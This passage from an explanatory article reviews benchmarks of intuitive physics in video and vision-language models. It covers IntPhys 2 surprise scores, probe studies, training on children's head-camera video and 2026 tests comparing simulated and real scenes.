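| Brick in the path | impossible | possible |
| No brick | possible | impossible |

The ball's movement and the brick each appear equally often in possible and impossible videos, so a model has to combine the two to tell which videos are possible. This removes the most obvious shortcuts, much as training on both easy and hard towers did in the neural stethoscope study.

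Vision language models answer a question about whether the video is plausible. Video-prediction models can't answer questions, so the researchers measure their "surprise" instead. The model processes part of a video and predicts what comes next. V-JEPA, a model from Meta, predicts features of the coming frames rather than the pixels themselves, so its surprise is

surprise = average of |predicted features − actual features|

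The model gets a pair right if its surprise is higher for the impossible video by any amount. Average errors of 0.401 for the impossible video and 0.400 for the possible one would count as a correct answer. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

The original IntPhys test used much simpler scenes, and V-JEPA has almost solved it:

| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
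| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% |
| People | not reported | 96% |

The human score is based on the majority vote of three people for each video. The models had some advantages. Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings for most models and reported the best result. The prediction models also compared two versions of a scene, while people judged one video at a time.

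V-JEPA's results limit how much of the gap the appearance of the images can explain. It was trained on natural video, yet it scored 98% on crude simulated scenes and only 54% on more realistic ones. If unfamiliar images were its main problem, it should have scored higher on the realistic scenes. Within IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2 also did no worse on scenes with realistic objects and backgrounds (59%) than on scenes with simple coloured shapes (54%).

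Bordes and colleagues think memory is a more likely cause. Objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer, and a model that has lost track of an object can't detect a violation when the object fails to reappear. Moving cameras make the task more complex, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the models were also close to chance when the camera stayed still.

### Information that the surprise score misses

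A model can score near chance on tests of surprise and still contain information useful for judging plausibility. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes to judge plausibility from the internal features of several video models, without changing the models.

They scored IntPhys 2 more strictly, counting a scene as correct only if both possible videos received higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Four of the 24 possible orderings of the scores meet this condition, so guessing gives about 17%. With the best kind of probe, VideoMAE reached 74% and V-JEPA 2 reached 66%.

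These probes learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark, so they may have picked up what violations look like in these scenes. Their scores measure in-distribution accuracy, whereas the surprise scores needed no labelled examples. The results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points for V-JEPA 2. But they show that near-chance surprise scores are poor evidence that a model lacks relevant information.

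The same method reached 95% on Minimal Video Pairs, a set of more natural videos in which two similar clips have opposite answers. The two tests cover different events and use different scoring, so the difference between 95% and 74% does not show a gap between natural and synthetic scenes.

Probes also helped V-JEPA 2 nearly match people on Physion, a set of simulated scenes in which the task is to predict whether two objects will touch. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 73% accuracy for the model and 74% for people. The model did better than people on scenes with towers (80% against 76%) but worse on scenes with dominoes (58% against 69%), which require following a chain of events.

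The model's answers differed from the human majority's on 26% of the videos, while the majorities of two halves of the human group differed on only about 5%. The 5% figure is low partly because averaging about 50 people hides individual differences. Two judges who are each right three-quarters of the time and make unrelated mistakes would disagree on about 38%. So the model shared some of people's mistakes, but despite their nearly equal accuracy, the model and people differed greatly in which scenes they got right.

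### Learning from a child's point of view

Children learn about physical events from a much narrower range of scenes than internet video offers, so the kind of video may matter more than the amount. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* by training a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

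On IntPhys 2, the model scored 50%, which is exactly chance. The comparison models did little better:

| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | the same head-camera recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | over 1.73 million hours of mixed video | 52% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough. The scores are consistent with that, but they are weak evidence about children's video in particular. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 3,600 times as much video and also scored near chance, so this test was unlikely to show an advantage for any type of training. The original IntPhys would be a better test because V-JEPA's scores have room to vary on it.

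The recordings also cover only a small part of what children experience. At 12 waking hours a day, 472 hours is less than six weeks. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that the videos do not record the children's own actions. They suggest adding movement data, such as the accelerometer readings in BabyView, a newer set of head-camera recordings.

They also plotted surprise over time and found that the curves for possible and impossible videos were nearly the same, even for a pair that every V-JEPA model classified correctly, so small amounts of noise could decide the answer. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) addresses this in models trained on BabyView by checking whether the prediction error is concentrated where and when the impossible event occurs. Without this check, a model could be credited with detecting the violation when its higher surprise came from an unrelated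 part of the picture.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Tests from the second half of 2026 cover newer models, but few allow a direct comparison between simulated and real scenes. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the video sources for several physics tests. IntPhys 2 uses only simulations, and CausalVQA uses only real footage. Others, such as PhysBench, combine the two, but a mixed test can show a gap only if researchers match the questions across simulated and real scenes and report a separate score for each.

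*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision language models can tell if videos of paired objects obey a physical law. For example, two blocks of different mass should slide down identical ramps in the same time. Gemini 3 Flash was right 66% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The test included both filmed and simulated videos, but Thozhiyoor and colleagues don't report separate scores for them. Nobody can film a violation of the laws of physics, so every violation was simulated. A model could therefore classify a video as physically possible just because it looks real. If a third of the videos were filmed, for instance, a model that classified all of those as possible and guessed on the rest would score about 67% without judging any motion.

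Video generators are still unreliable at physics too. In the same study, six generators continued scenes from real first frames. None scored above 0.42 out of 1 for keeping the two objects' motions consistent, though all scored around 0.8 for visual quality. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight generators on 40 tasks in areas including mechanics, optics and fluids, and the best scored 57.76 out of 100.

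*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a matched test of frontier models. It tested 26 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on rendered scenes of solar installation and vehicle repair. It also used real photographs for three of the tasks: reading a tape measure, rating how badly a car is damaged, and naming which side of a car is visible.

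Models that did well on the rendered pictures also tended to do well on the photographs. Across 22 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.79 on each question, where 1 means an identical order. This makes rendered pictures useful for choosing between models. Accuracy could still be lower on photographs, because the ranking would stay the same if every model lost 20 points.

The questions also concern what is visible, not what will happen next. But some test skills needed to judge stability, and current models are still poor at these even in rendered scenes. On average, models read a tape measure to within an eighth of an inch only 11% of the time, and the best models managed 36%. Models also described upright tapes as leaning 75% of the time, and more often when the camera was tilted. A model that makes this mistake may well misjudge whether a tower leans, in a photograph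 or a simulation.
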